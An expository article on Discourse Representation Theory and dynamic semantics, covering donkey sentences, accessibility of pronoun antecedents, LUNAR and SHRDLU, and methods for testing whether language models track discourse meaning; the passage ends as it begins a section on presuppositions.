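# Discourse Representation Theory and the question of whether language models understand text

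## What it means to compute the meaning of a text

Formal semantics uses mathematical logic to study meaning in ordinary languages. Its working assumption is that someone who knows what a sentence means knows at least what the world must be like for it to be true. Discourse Representation Theory (DRT), which Hans Kamp introduced in 1981, applies that assumption to whole texts. In Kamp's account, a hearer builds one representation of everything said so far and adds to it with each new sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discourse Representation Theory*, Irene Heim independently developed a very similar theory in 1982.

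Theories like this are explicit enough to implement as programs, and some programmers have done so. Language models now do most practical work with text. They are neural networks trained to predict text, and nobody gives them a definition of meaning. Whether they understand text is disputed, partly because people mean different things by "understand". Formal semantics gives the word one definite meaning and provides some definite tests for it.

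### Truth in a world of three individuals

Imagine a world that contains two farmers, Pedro and Juan, and a donkey, Platero. Pedro owns Platero, and only Platero is grey. This description is a complete logical model, which is a set of individuals and a record of which predicates hold of which individuals. Sentences about this world translate into formulas, and five symbols are enough for nearly everything that follows.

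| Symbol | Read as | Sentence | Formula | In this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∧ | and | Pedro is a farmer and Platero is grey. | farmer(Pedro) ∧ grey(Platero) | true |
| ¬ | not | Juan does not own Platero. | ¬owns(Juan, Platero) | true |
| → | if … then | If Pedro owns Platero, Pedro is grey. | owns(Pedro, Platero) → grey(Pedro) | false |
| ∃ | there is | Something is grey. | ∃x grey(x) | true |
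| ∀ | for every | Everything is grey. | ∀x grey(x) | false |

A formula with → is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. So "If Juan owns Platero, Juan is grey" is true here simply because Juan does not own Platero. Most people find this odd, but the translation of "every" depends on it. "Every donkey is grey" becomes ∀x(donkey(x) → grey(x)), which has to hold for each of the three individuals. It holds for Pedro and Juan because they are not donkeys, and for Platero because Platero is grey. With ∧ in place of →, the formula would mean that everything is a grey donkey. "Some donkey is grey" does use ∧ and becomes ∃x(donkey(x) ∧ grey(x)), so replacing "every" with "some" changes both the quantifier and the connective.

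The truth conditions of a sentence are what the world must be like for it to be true. A reader can know them without knowing whether the sentence is true, because they only specify what to check. If someone painted the donkey Platero brown, "Every donkey is grey" would become false, but its meaning would stay the same.

One text entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "Pedro owns a grey donkey" entails "Pedro owns a donkey". "Pedro owns a donkey" does not entail "Some donkey is grey". Both sentences are true in the world above, but in the version where Platero is brown, the first is true and the second is false. One such case is enough to refute an entailment, whereas establishing one requires checking every possible situation or giving a proof.

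### Building meanings from parts

English has no longest sentence, so nobody can have learned the truth conditions of its sentences one by one. The usual explanation of how speakers know them is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way grammar combines them. Around 1970 the American logician Richard Montague tried to show that English could have a compositional semantics as exact as that of a logician's artificial language. In this style of analysis, each rule of grammar has a matching rule of meaning. "Is grey" contributes the set of grey things, and "every donkey" contributes a test that a set passes if it contains all the donkeys. "Every donkey is grey" is therefore true if the set of grey things passes that test. Replacing "every" with "no" changes only the test. The formal semantics of the 1970s grew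 out of Montague's work.

It had trouble with texts as short as "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey." The word "it" is an instance of anaphora, meaning its interpretation depends on an earlier expression, its antecedent. Logicians had two standard treatments of such pronouns. In "Pedro beats his donkey", "his" can take its reference from the name "Pedro". In "No farmer beats his donkey", "his" has nobody to refer to, and it behaves like the x in a formula, bound by "no farmer".

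Neither treatment suits "it". Suppose "a donkey" works like a name and picks out some particular animal. Then "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" ought to mean that there is a certain donkey Pedro fails to own. What it actually means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that Pedro owns none, and after it the sentence "It is grey" has nothing to be about. Suppose instead that "a donkey" works like ∃. The first sentence is then ∃x(donkey(x) ∧ owns(Pedro, x)), and the closing bracket arrives with the full stop. The second sentence contributes grey(x), with an x that nothing governs any more. What a reader takes from the two sentences together is

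∃x(donkey(x) ∧ owns(Pedro, x) ∧ grey(x)),

which is a perfectly ordinary formula. Logic can express the meaning of the text. What a theory of single sentences lacks is a principled way to get there, since it has finished with the first sentence before the second one comes along.

A different difficulty with pronouns, choosing among the possible antecedents, is easy to confuse with this one. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, imagined city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". If the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", "they" refers to the women instead of the councilmen. Both versions have the same grammar and the same possible antecedents, so a reader can choose between them only by knowing about councils and demonstrators. DRT is a theory of which antecedents a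 pronoun may have, and it doesn't explain most of the choice among them.

### Meaning as a program

Well before DRT, computer scientists had turned truth conditions into procedures that a machine could execute. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, called this procedural semantics and traced the idea to a 1967 Harvard thesis, which took the notion of truth conditions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In this approach, the meaning of a question is a program, and running the program over a database produces the answer. The database serves as the logical model.

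The best-known result was LUNAR, a system built with NASA support so that geologists could question the chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks in English. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 measurements. From "Every sample contains silicon" it would build an expression like this one:

`(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (CONTAIN X SIO2))`

This is a formula with ∀, written slightly differently, and it is also a working LISP program. One routine supplies the samples one at a time, and another, CONTAIN, checks the table for each. Because "every" stands outside the verb and governs it, the notation also distinguishes "Every sample contains some element" from "There is some element that every sample contains", which need different programs and can have different answers.

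In a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR understood and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of what Woods called trivial clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10% because of real problems of parsing or interpretation. People phrased their questions freely, without coaching, but the questions had to be about the contents of the database and could not include comparatives, which the system could not yet handle. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* puts the number of questions at 111 and adds that LUNAR had much more difficulty with questions from people who were not geologists. The 78% is therefore a good score on questions from the people most likely to ask what the database could answer. LUNAR never went into regular use.

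SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT at about the same time, could also hold a conversation. Its world was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a robot arm to move them. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) gives the program that SHRDLU would construct for "a red cube which supports a pyramid". The program has five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. If a check fails, the system goes back to its last choice and tries another object. In logical notation, the same description would be two ∃s followed by conditions joined by ∧, so the meaning of the phrase is again its truth conditions plus a method for testing them.

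Winograd's sample dialogue shows how SHRDLU used earlier conversation to interpret a phrase. The user types "grasp the pyramid". The word "the" has its own procedure, which looks for a single object that fits the description. The scene holds three pyramids, so SHRDLU prints that it does not understand which one the user means. A little later the user asks what the box contains, and a search of the database yields the blue pyramid and the blue block. The user then asks, "what is the pyramid supported by?" The scene still holds three pyramids, but SHRDLU records when the user or the computer last mentioned each object, and the blue pyramid has just been mentioned. The procedure puts that pyramid's internal name into the description, and the system searches for whatever supports it and answers that it is the box.

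So SHRDLU carried information from one sentence to the next, and it handled "it" and "one" in similar ways. Winograd described these methods as heuristics that roughly approximate what people do. He gave no general account of which earlier phrases make something available for later reference.

Other answers in the dialogue show a limit that SHRDLU shared with LUNAR. When asked whether a block can support a pyramid, SHRDLU finds an example on the table and prints yes. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it prints that it does not know, because no example is in view and it cannot examine its own programs for the answer. Searching a database determines what is true in one logical model, but questions about what can or must be true, and questions of entailment generally, concern all models. Woods was aware of this and noted that LUNAR's expressions could in principle also serve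 as premises for a theorem prover, though in practice LUNAR mostly ran them as searches.

### Why the small worlds stayed small

The obvious obstacle was labour, because in both systems somebody had to write a definition for each word. CONTAIN, for example, was defined by a routine that read a chemistry table. SHRDLU stopped when it reached the word "steeple", but once a user defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could build one. The words in a newspaper can't be defined from such a short list of parts.

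More words would not have been enough, as an example from Winograd shows. Someone says they dropped a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". Most likely the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is the table. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, because someone might polish a table after spilling Coke on it, but not after breaking it. To follow this, a listener has to know about bottles, tools and spills, and also has to work out why the speaker is mentioning the accident. Winograd had restricted SHRDLU to a tiny world because he could not give a program everything a person brings to a conversation. The restriction made the program possible, but it also excluded the kind of knowledge this example requires.

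According to Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, researchers expected to build a fragile demonstration and then steadily make it robust, but the second step proved far harder than they had thought. The Lighthill report, an influential British review of artificial intelligence, concluded that extending SHRDLU's methods to a wider subject would lead to a "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities to search. Hesse also tested some current systems on the old dialogue, with a maximum score of 41. A modern port of SHRDLU scored 13, probably because the surviving code is not the version that produced the famous conversation. OpenAI's language model gpt-5-pro scored 38. It received the state of the blocks as structured text and had commands for moving the arm, and its run took almost five and a half hours and cost $95 in computing. Hesse ran the test once and calls the scoring "a bit ad-hoc", so small differences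 mean little. Still, gpt-5-pro was not built for the blocks world, and it handled nearly all of a conversation that once required a purpose-built program.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To do this, its network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Training adjusts the network, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and answer questions. No one supplies formulas, a database or a rule for pronouns at any stage.

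Researchers who want to know what such a network has picked up about meaning can look at its probabilities. The standard measure is surprisal, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, define for the word wᵢ in a text as

surprisal(wᵢ) = log 1/P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

The expression after "log" is one divided by the probability of the word given all the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. An experimenter can then hold a sentence fixed and vary what precedes it. "He dreamed of the harvest" follows naturally from "A farmer worked in the field" and badly from "Every farmer worked in the field". If a language model captures this difference, the sentence should have a lower surprisal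 in the first case. The experimenter doesn't have to give a chatbot instructions or rely on it to follow them. But surprisal also depends on everything else that makes words likely or unlikely, such as how common they are, so the comparisons need careful design. Calculating it also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. Zhu and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4o for that reason.

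Prompting is simpler. The experimenter asks a question in words and marks the reply. In the task known as natural language inference, which tests the textbook notion of entailment, the experimenter gives the language model two sentences and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Prompting works on any system that accepts questions. Its weakness is that a correct reply may come from a superficial clue, such as a "not" in the second sentence, and a wrong one may come from a confusing question.

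A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activations, such as whether a box in a story is empty at a given point. If the probe succeeds on stories that were not in its training data, the activations contain that information in a recoverable form. The network may still not use the information when it produces an answer. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

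### Three questions for every case

A logical theory, a program from 1971 and a neural network are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: what does it build from the text, what counts as success, and what does failure look like?

LUNAR built a program that anyone could read. It succeeded when it returned the right answer from the table, and a specialist could usually trace a failure to a bad dictionary entry or a misread sentence. Working out what a language model builds is a research problem, because researchers can inspect its activations but have no key to what they mean. Whether the model succeeds depends on which test the experimenter chose, and its failures can be hard to spot because a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. SHRDLU, by contrast, stopped and printed a message when it reached an unknown word. DRT builds a structure whose every part has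 a definition, and the structure's truth conditions follow from those definitions. DRT is also a theory about hearers, so it can fail in a way that LUNAR could not, because people may accept a pronoun that the theory rules out or reject one that it allows.

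## Discourse Representation Theory from sentences to truth conditions

In "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey", the pronoun picks up the donkey, even though "a donkey" is neither a name nor an ordinary ∃. After "Pedro doesn't own a donkey", the same pronoun has nothing to pick up. Similar trouble turns up inside single sentences:

- If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it.
- Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it.

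Philosophers call these donkey sentences. Scholastic logicians already discussed them, and Peter Geach revived the problem in 1962. Neither sentence is about any particular donkey, so "a donkey" cannot be working as a name. On its most natural reading, the sentence about farmers means that every farmer beats every donkey he owns:

∀x∀y((farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y)) → beats(x, y)).

Somehow "a donkey" has turned into a ∀. Keeping it as an ∃ doesn't work. A word-for-word translation of the sentence about Pedro gives

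∃y(donkey(y) ∧ owns(Pedro, y)) → beats(Pedro, y),

where the last y stands outside the brackets and nothing governs it. Moving the closing bracket to the end gives

∃y(donkey(y) ∧ (owns(Pedro, y) → beats(Pedro, y))).

Now ∃ governs every y, but a formula with → is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true if there is even one donkey that Pedro does not own. Nobody understands the sentence that way. A further rule could turn "a" into ∀ in these positions and move it to the front, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a rule would be ad hoc and would make many false predictions about other sentences.

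Extending a quantifier's scope across a sentence boundary also gives the wrong truth conditions. The handbook chapter *Discourse Representation Theory* (Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle 2011) compares "Exactly one delegate arrived. She registered" with "Exactly one delegate arrived and registered". Suppose three delegates arrived and one of them registered. The version with "and" is then true, but the two-sentence version is false. If "exactly one delegate" took scope over the whole text, the two versions would mean the same.

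Kamp's solution was to treat "a donkey" as having no quantifier of its own. In DRT the phrase only introduces a discourse referent, a marker for something under discussion, and the information that it is a donkey. The phrase amounts to "some donkey" or "every donkey" depending on where the marker is in the representation.

### Building the representation

A discourse representation structure (DRS) consists of a list of discourse referents and a list of conditions on them. Suppose a conversation opens with "A farmer chased a donkey". Each indefinite phrase introduces a new referent and a condition, and the verb adds a condition that relates the two:

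[x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

Kamp and many others draw the same structure as a box, with the referents at the top:

```
┌──────────────┐
│ x  y         │
├──────────────┤
│ farmer(x)    │
│ donkey(y)    │
│ chased(x, y) │
└──────────────┘
```

The DRS is true if some farmer chased some donkey. It contains no ∧ or ∃. Conditions listed side by side are read as conjoined, and the definition of truth below supplies the existential quantification.

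The next sentence is "He caught it". Taken alone, it yields an unfinished DRS,

[v?, w? : caught(v, w)],

where the question marks flag referents that still need an antecedent. The hearer merges this with the DRS for the text so far, which simply means pooling the referents and pooling the conditions. If K has the referents U and the conditions Con, and K′ has U′ and Con′, then

K ⊕ K′ = ⟨U ∪ U′, Con ∪ Con′⟩.

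Here the merge produces

[x, y, v?, w? : farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(v, w)].

The hearer then resolves the pronouns by equating each flagged referent with an earlier one. The obvious choice is v = x and w = y, which simplifies the DRS to

[x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(x, y)].

This is true if a farmer chased and caught a donkey, as it should be. "A farmer chased a donkey and he caught it" leads to the same DRS, because DRT treats both "and" and a full stop as a merge.

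The merge itself doesn't determine that v = x. In the version that Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle describe, each pronoun restricts what its antecedent can be. "He" needs an antecedent that is human and male, and "it" needs one that isn't human. To interpret "A delegate arrived. She registered", the hearer has to know that a delegate can be a woman, and then adds to the DRS that this one is. Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle admit that such checks may draw on open-ended knowledge of the world. Resolving the pronoun in Winograd's example about the councilmen and demonstrators would require a great deal of this knowledge.

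Kamp's 1981 version did all this in a single pass. Its rules broke down the new sentence's grammatical tree from the top down inside the existing DRS, and the rule for a pronoun had to choose an antecedent as soon as it was applied. Most later versions first build a DRS for the sentence, then merge it into the existing one. Kamp and his colleagues have also switched to this method, partly because it handles presuppositions better.

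### The DRS language and its truth conditions

To handle "not", "or" and "if", a DRS has to be able to contain other DRSs. If K and K′ are DRSs, the following are conditions:

- P(x₁, …, xₙ), a predicate with the right number of referents
- x = y
- ¬K
- K ∨ K′
- K ⇒ K′

"Pedro doesn't own a donkey" becomes [x : Pedro(x), ¬[y : donkey(y), owns(x, y)]], which is a box inside a box. The name is a predicate here, so Pedro(x) means that x is the individual named Pedro.

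An embedding connects a DRS to a logical model by assigning individuals in the model to discourse referents. Embeddings are partial, so one may assign a value to x but not to y. An embedding g extends f to K, written f[K]g, if g keeps all the values of f and adds a value for each referent in K's own list and for nothing else. The definition of when an embedding f verifies a DRS or a condition has one clause for each kind of expression.

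| Expression | f verifies it if and only if |
|---|---|
| a DRS K | f verifies every condition in K |
| P(x₁, …, xₙ) | P holds of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) in the logical model |
| x = y | f(x) and f(y) are the same individual |
| ¬K | no g with f[K]g verifies K |
| K ∨ K′ | some g with f[K]g verifies K, or some g with f[K′]g verifies K′ |
| K ⇒ K′ | for every g with f[K]g that verifies K, some h with g[K′]h verifies K′ |

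A DRS is true in a logical model if some embedding that has values for exactly the referents in its list verifies it.

In the small world of the previous section, Pedro owns the donkey Platero and Juan owns nothing. To check "Pedro doesn't own a donkey", we start with the embedding that assigns Pedro to x. Extending it with Platero for y verifies the inner box, so the condition with ¬ fails and the sentence is false. To check the same sentence about Juan, we assign Juan to x. None of the three individuals we can try for y is a donkey that Juan owns, so the condition with ¬ holds and the sentence is true.

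The universal force of "a donkey" in "If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it" comes from the clause for ⇒. With the pronouns resolved, the DRS is

[x : Pedro(x), [y : donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y)]].

The clause covers every extension that verifies the left box, and each such extension picks out a donkey that Pedro owns, so Pedro must beat every donkey he owns. When "a donkey" adds its referent to the outermost box instead, the word "some" in the definition of truth gives it existential force. The phrase makes the same contribution in both cases, so DRT needs no special rule to turn ∃ into ∀.

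### Which antecedents a pronoun can have

Merging the DRSs for "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" and "It is grey" gives

[x, z? : Pedro(x), ¬[y : donkey(y), owns(x, y)], grey(z)].

Suppose the hearer tries to interpret "it" as the donkey by adding the condition z = y to the outer box. An embedding f for the outer box assigns values only to x and z, so f(y) is undefined and the clause for = cannot compare it with f(z). Only the extensions of f used to check the inner box assign a value to y, and ¬ holds only if every one of them fails to satisfy that box.

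DRT states the general pattern as a relation between DRSs, accessibility. Every DRS is accessible to itself. The rest depends on the conditions that a DRS K contains:

- If K contains ¬K′, K is accessible to K′.
- If K contains K′ ∨ K″, K is accessible to both K′ and K″.
- If K contains K′ ⇒ K″, K is accessible to K′, and K′ is accessible to K″.

The relation is also transitive, so in the last case K is accessible to K″ as well. A pronoun can pick up a referent only from a DRS that is accessible to the one containing the pronoun's own referent. In a diagram with ¬ and ⇒, this means looking for the referent to the left of and up from the pronoun.

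These accessibility rules follow from the verification clauses and need no separate stipulation. To check a DRS K that contains K′ ⇒ K″, one starts with an embedding f for K, extends f to some g for K′, and extends g to some h for K″. An extension keeps every existing value. If x belongs to K and y to K′, then h(x) = f(x) and h(y) = g(y), so both referents have the right values when one evaluates K″. But f has no value for y, so nothing in K itself can refer back to y. The clause for ∨ extends f to each box separately, so a referent in one half of an "or" has no value in the other half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot change accessibility without also revising the truth conditions. This makes the theory easier to test, because a pronoun that violates the accessibility predictions is also evidence against the truth conditions.

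Here is what the theory predicts for the last "it" in some short texts.

| Text | Where "a donkey" puts its referent | Can the last "it" pick it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey. | outer box | yes |
| Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey. | inside ¬ | no |
| If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it. | left of ⇒ | yes |
| If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it. It is grey. | left of ⇒ | no |
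| Every farmer owns a donkey. It is grey. | right of ⇒ | no |

Names are an exception because their referents go into the outermost box wherever the names appear. "If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it" can therefore continue with "He is cruel" but not with "It is grey".

People don't always agree with these predictions. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1991), in *Dynamic Predicate Logic*, collect some well-known counterexamples:

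- "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one."
- "It is not true that John doesn't own a car. It is red."
- "Either there is no bathroom here, or it is in a funny place."

All three sound acceptable, but basic DRT rules them out. It rules out the bathroom example for two reasons, since the referent is under a negation and also in the wrong half of an "or". The clauses for "every", "not" and "or" can be rewritten to make referents accessible outside them, but Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that this leaves open why the referents are accessible in some contexts and not in others. Emiel Krahmer and Reinhard Muskens developed a variant, Double Negation DRT, in which two negations cancel out, and Krahmer later added presuppositions to it in *Presuppositional Discourse Representation Theory*. Because basic DRT is too strict in places, someone who uses accessibility to test people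 or language models should not count it as a mistake when they accept the red car example.

### Two farmers and three donkeys

Suppose farmer 1 owns donkeys 1 and 2 but beats only donkey 1, and farmer 2 owns donkey 3 and beats it. Is it true that every farmer who owns a donkey beats it? In the simplest version of DRT, "every" produces the same kind of condition as "if":

[ : [x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y)]]

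The outer box has no referents, so the check begins with an empty embedding. The left box has two referents and there are five individuals, so there are 25 ways to extend the embedding to that box, and only three of them verify it.

| Embedding | x | y | Does it verify beats(x, y)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | farmer 1 | donkey 1 | yes |
| g₂ | farmer 1 | donkey 2 | no |
| g₃ | farmer 2 | donkey 3 | yes |

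The right box introduces no referents either, so extending g₂ to it adds nothing, g₂ fails, and the sentence is false. These truth conditions give the sentence its strong reading, which is true only if every farmer beats every donkey he owns.

On the weak reading, the sentence is true if each farmer who owns a donkey beats at least one of his donkeys. Farmer 1 beats donkey 1 and farmer 2 beats donkey 3, so this condition is met. The strong reading requires every embedding to succeed, while the weak reading groups the embeddings by farmer and requires only one success in each group.

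To state both readings exactly, DRT can use a separate condition for "every", K(∀x)K′.

- Strong: f verifies K(∀x)K′ if and only if, for every g with f[K]g that verifies K, some h with g[K′]h verifies K′.
- Weak: f verifies K(∀x)K′ if and only if, for every individual d that is the value of x in some g with f[K]g that verifies K, at least one such g has an extension h with g[K′]h that verifies K′.

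Both clauses require only some h that verifies the right box, because that box can have referents of its own. In "Every farmer who owns a donkey gives it a carrot", the right box is [z : carrot(z), gives(x, z, y)]. If all extensions had to verify this box, every individual in the world, including the farmers and donkeys, would have to be a carrot that the farmer gives to the donkey.

Most people take the sentence about beating in the strong sense. "Every farmer who owns a tractor uses it to drive to church on Sundays" has the same grammar, but people take it in the weak sense, since a farmer would drive only one tractor to church. Conditionals vary too. Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss an example from Lenhart Schubert and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which someone says that if they have a quarter in their pocket, they will put it in the parking meter. Under the clause for ⇒, this person must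 put in every quarter they have. If "if A, B" is instead defined as "either not A, or A and B", they need to put in only one.

"Some farmers who own a donkey beat it" has only a weak reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the distinction "somewhat mysterious" and says it is not clear why sentences with universal quantifiers in particular allow both readings. DRT can define the two readings, but it does not predict which one a hearer will choose. So a tester who describes the two farmers to a language model and asks whether every farmer who owns a donkey beats it can't simply mark "yes" as wrong, because it may be correct on the weak reading.

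The list of three embeddings also helps explain Irene Heim's argument against treating "a donkey" as a quantifier. "If a farmer owns a donkey, he usually beats it" can naturally be paraphrased as "In most cases in which a farmer owns a donkey, he beats it". In the example, there are three such cases and he beats the donkey in two, so the sentence is true. With "always" or "never" it would be false, and with "sometimes" it would be true. The adverb seems to determine the quantity, while "a farmer" and "a donkey" only supply the cases to be counted, as one would expect if indefinites have no quantifier of their own. Groenendijk and Stokhof, who proposed a different ∃, reply that the argument works only against the traditional ∃, whose effect stops at its closing bracket.

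### Whether the theory needs its boxes

In DRT a sentence has truth conditions only indirectly. It prompts the hearer to change a DRS, and the DRS has truth conditions. Kamp maintained in 1981 that the theory needed this intermediate level, and some examples seem to support him. "A delegate arrived" is true in the same situations as "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive", but only the first can be followed by "She registered". The linguist Barbara Partee gave a more natural example. Someone who has dropped ten marbles can say they found all of them except for one and add, "It is probably under the sofa." If they say they found only nine of them, the same addition is odd, even though it is obvious that one marble is missing.

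If meaning is only truth conditions, the two reports of the lost marble mean the same thing and must differ in some other way. The DRS is a natural place to locate the difference, because only one report adds a referent for the missing marble to it. But one can also conclude that meaning includes more than truth conditions, as Heim did in 1982. Groenendijk and Stokhof took this approach further.

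Heim's theory is called file change semantics, after the idea that a hearer keeps a file with a card for each thing under discussion. The hearer starts a new card for an indefinite phrase and adds to an old one for a pronoun. The meaning of a sentence is its context change potential, a function that turns the hearer's information before the sentence into the information afterwards. Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle formulate this information as a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and an embedding. A possible world is a logical model that might, for all the hearer knows, be the real one.

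Suppose a hearer knows everything about the small world with Pedro, Juan and Platero except the donkey's colour. Platero is grey in world w₁ and brown in world w₂. Ignoring the referent for Pedro, the hearer's information develops like this:

- At the start: ⟨w₁, no referents⟩ and ⟨w₂, no referents⟩.
- After "Pedro owns a donkey": ⟨w₁, y = Platero⟩ and ⟨w₂, y = Platero⟩.
- After "It is grey": ⟨w₁, y = Platero⟩.

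The hearer learns nothing new about the world from the opening sentence, since it rules out neither world. It still changes the hearer's information by introducing y, which later sentences can refer to. The second sentence rules out w₂. If the conversation had begun with a sentence that didn't introduce y, the function for "It is grey", with "it" as y, would have been undefined. Two sentences can therefore be true in exactly the same possible worlds and still differ in meaning, as the sentences about the delegate do.

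Groenendijk and Stokhof's Dynamic Predicate Logic (DPL) uses the formulas of ordinary predicate logic instead of DRT's boxes, but changes what the formulas mean. The idea comes from computer science. In *Dynamic Semantics*, van Eijck and Visser (2009) name the semantics of programming languages such as C as the main inspiration for dynamic semantics generally. A program takes a computer from one state to another, and a state can be described by the values of its variables. Likewise, a DPL formula denotes a relation between assignments of individuals to variables, which is a set of pairs ⟨g, h⟩ where g is a possible input and h a possible output.

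- An atomic formula such as grey(x) is a test. If g satisfies it, the output is g itself, and otherwise there is no output.
- φ ∧ ψ runs φ first and then runs ψ on whatever φ has produced. So ⟨g, h⟩ belongs to φ ∧ ψ if there is some k such that ⟨g, k⟩ belongs to φ and ⟨k, h⟩ to ψ.
- ∃xφ gives x any new value and then runs φ.
- ¬φ is a test as well. It returns g unchanged if φ has no output for g, and otherwise returns nothing.

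A formula is true for an input if it has at least one output. The word-for-word translation of "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey" is

∃x(donkey(x) ∧ owns(Pedro, x)) ∧ grey(x).

We can see what DPL does with the last x by adding a second donkey, the brown Canelo, to the small world and having Pedro own both. The input g might assign Juan to x, but ∃x resets x, so its value can now be Pedro, Juan, Platero or Canelo. The test donkey(x) leaves Platero and Canelo, and both also pass owns(Pedro, x). The closing bracket doesn't change these two assignments, which become the inputs to grey(x). Only the one in which x is Platero passes. The text is true because there is an output, and x still stands for Platero if the speaker says more about the donkey.

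If Pedro owns no donkey and we put ¬ in front of ∃, the first conjunct succeeds and returns g unchanged, so x still stands for Juan. The second conjunct then tests whether Juan, rather than a donkey, is grey.

In the same way, the conditional tests whether every output of its first part is an input on which its second part succeeds. This gives ∃ its universal force in donkey sentences. "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it" becomes

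∀x((farmer(x) ∧ ∃y(donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y))) → beats(x, y)),

with "farmer who owns a donkey" intact as a part of the formula. DRT's box for this sentence has no such part, and it is no longer possible to tell from the final DRS for "A farmer chased a donkey. He caught it" which conditions came from which sentence. For Groenendijk and Stokhof this was the point of the exercise, because they wanted to build the meaning of a text step by step from the meanings of its parts.

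The change in meaning affects entailment. φ and ¬¬φ are true for the same inputs, but ¬¬φ passes on no new value for x, so the two are no longer interchangeable. The order of the premises also matters. If every indefinite uses the variable x, "A farmer is rich. A farmer is cruel" entails "He is cruel", but reversing the two sentences removes the entailment. Linglib's *Groenendijk & Stokhof (1991)*, part of a library of formalised linguistics, lists DPL's treatment of donkey sentences and its failure of double negation among its verified claims.

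Groenendijk and Stokhof translated DRSs into DPL by turning the referents into a string of ∃s, followed by the conditions joined by ∧. They proved that the translation preserves meaning, in the dynamic sense of input and output, so DPL can express without boxes anything that the core of DRT can express with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DPL and similar theories proved Kamp's claim wrong for the 1981 theory, but the claim still holds for some extensions of it, such as the treatments of presupposition and of reports about what people believe. The encyclopedia also suggests that DPL may not be as free of representations as its reputation implies, because an assignment gives values to variables, which are bits of language.

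DPL also does less than DRT. Van Leusen and Muskens (2003), in *Construction by Description in Discourse Representation*, note that its input must already have indices showing which pronoun belongs to which antecedent. In the worked example, someone had already decided to translate "it" as x. In DRT, that decision is part of building the DRS, so DPL leaves part of what the boxes do to an earlier stage that it does not describe.

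Boxes turned out to be compatible with building meanings from parts. DPL gives meanings to whole sentences but not to phrases such as "a donkey". Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Dynamic Montague Grammar* added meanings for such phrases. Muskens's *Combining Montague Semantics and Discourse Representation* (1996) achieved much the same while keeping the boxes, by treating each box as a relation between embeddings in ordinary type logic, the kind of logic Montague had used. Stokhof (2020) reports that some semanticists think none of this was necessary. They hold that a static theory, with truth conditions alone, can describe the facts equally well and explain them better.

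Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguished two easily confused claims. The first is that people form mental representations when they understand language. The second is that a theory of meaning needs a level of representation that carries information beyond the meaning itself. They rejected only the second, as unproven, and thought semantics could proceed whether or not the first is true.

The distinction is useful for language models because nobody can read a network's activations the way one reads a box. DRT and DPL agree about which pronouns work and when a text is true, although only DRT builds boxes. So even perfect answers about donkeys would not show that a language model builds anything like a DRS, but they could show that it keeps the right information, such as the fact that a donkey is available for later mention after "Pedro owns a donkey". The texts about delegates and marbles are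 good tests of this, because knowing when each sentence is true is not enough to get them right. A language model might still get a few of them right by using a superficial clue, such as avoiding "it" after any sentence with "not". Examples like the red car, where "it" is fine after two negations, can expose that shortcut.

A failure would be easier to interpret than a success. If a language model consistently treats "Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey" as no worse than "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey", it is missing a distinction found in every theory in this section, regardless of the format of the model's internal representations.

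## Presuppositions in theory, in people and in language models

"Pedro beats his donkey" conveys that Pedro has a donkey and that he beats it. "Pedro doesn't beat his donkey" and "Does Pedro beat his donkey?" don't convey that he beats it. But all three sentences take it for granted that he has a donkey, so this is a presupposition of each of them. Linguists call an expression that introduces a presupposition a trigger. Possessives such as "his donkey" are triggers, and so are "know", "stop", "again" and "too". For example, "Theo stopped smoking" presupposes that Theo used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten kinds of trigger and calls them only a small sample.

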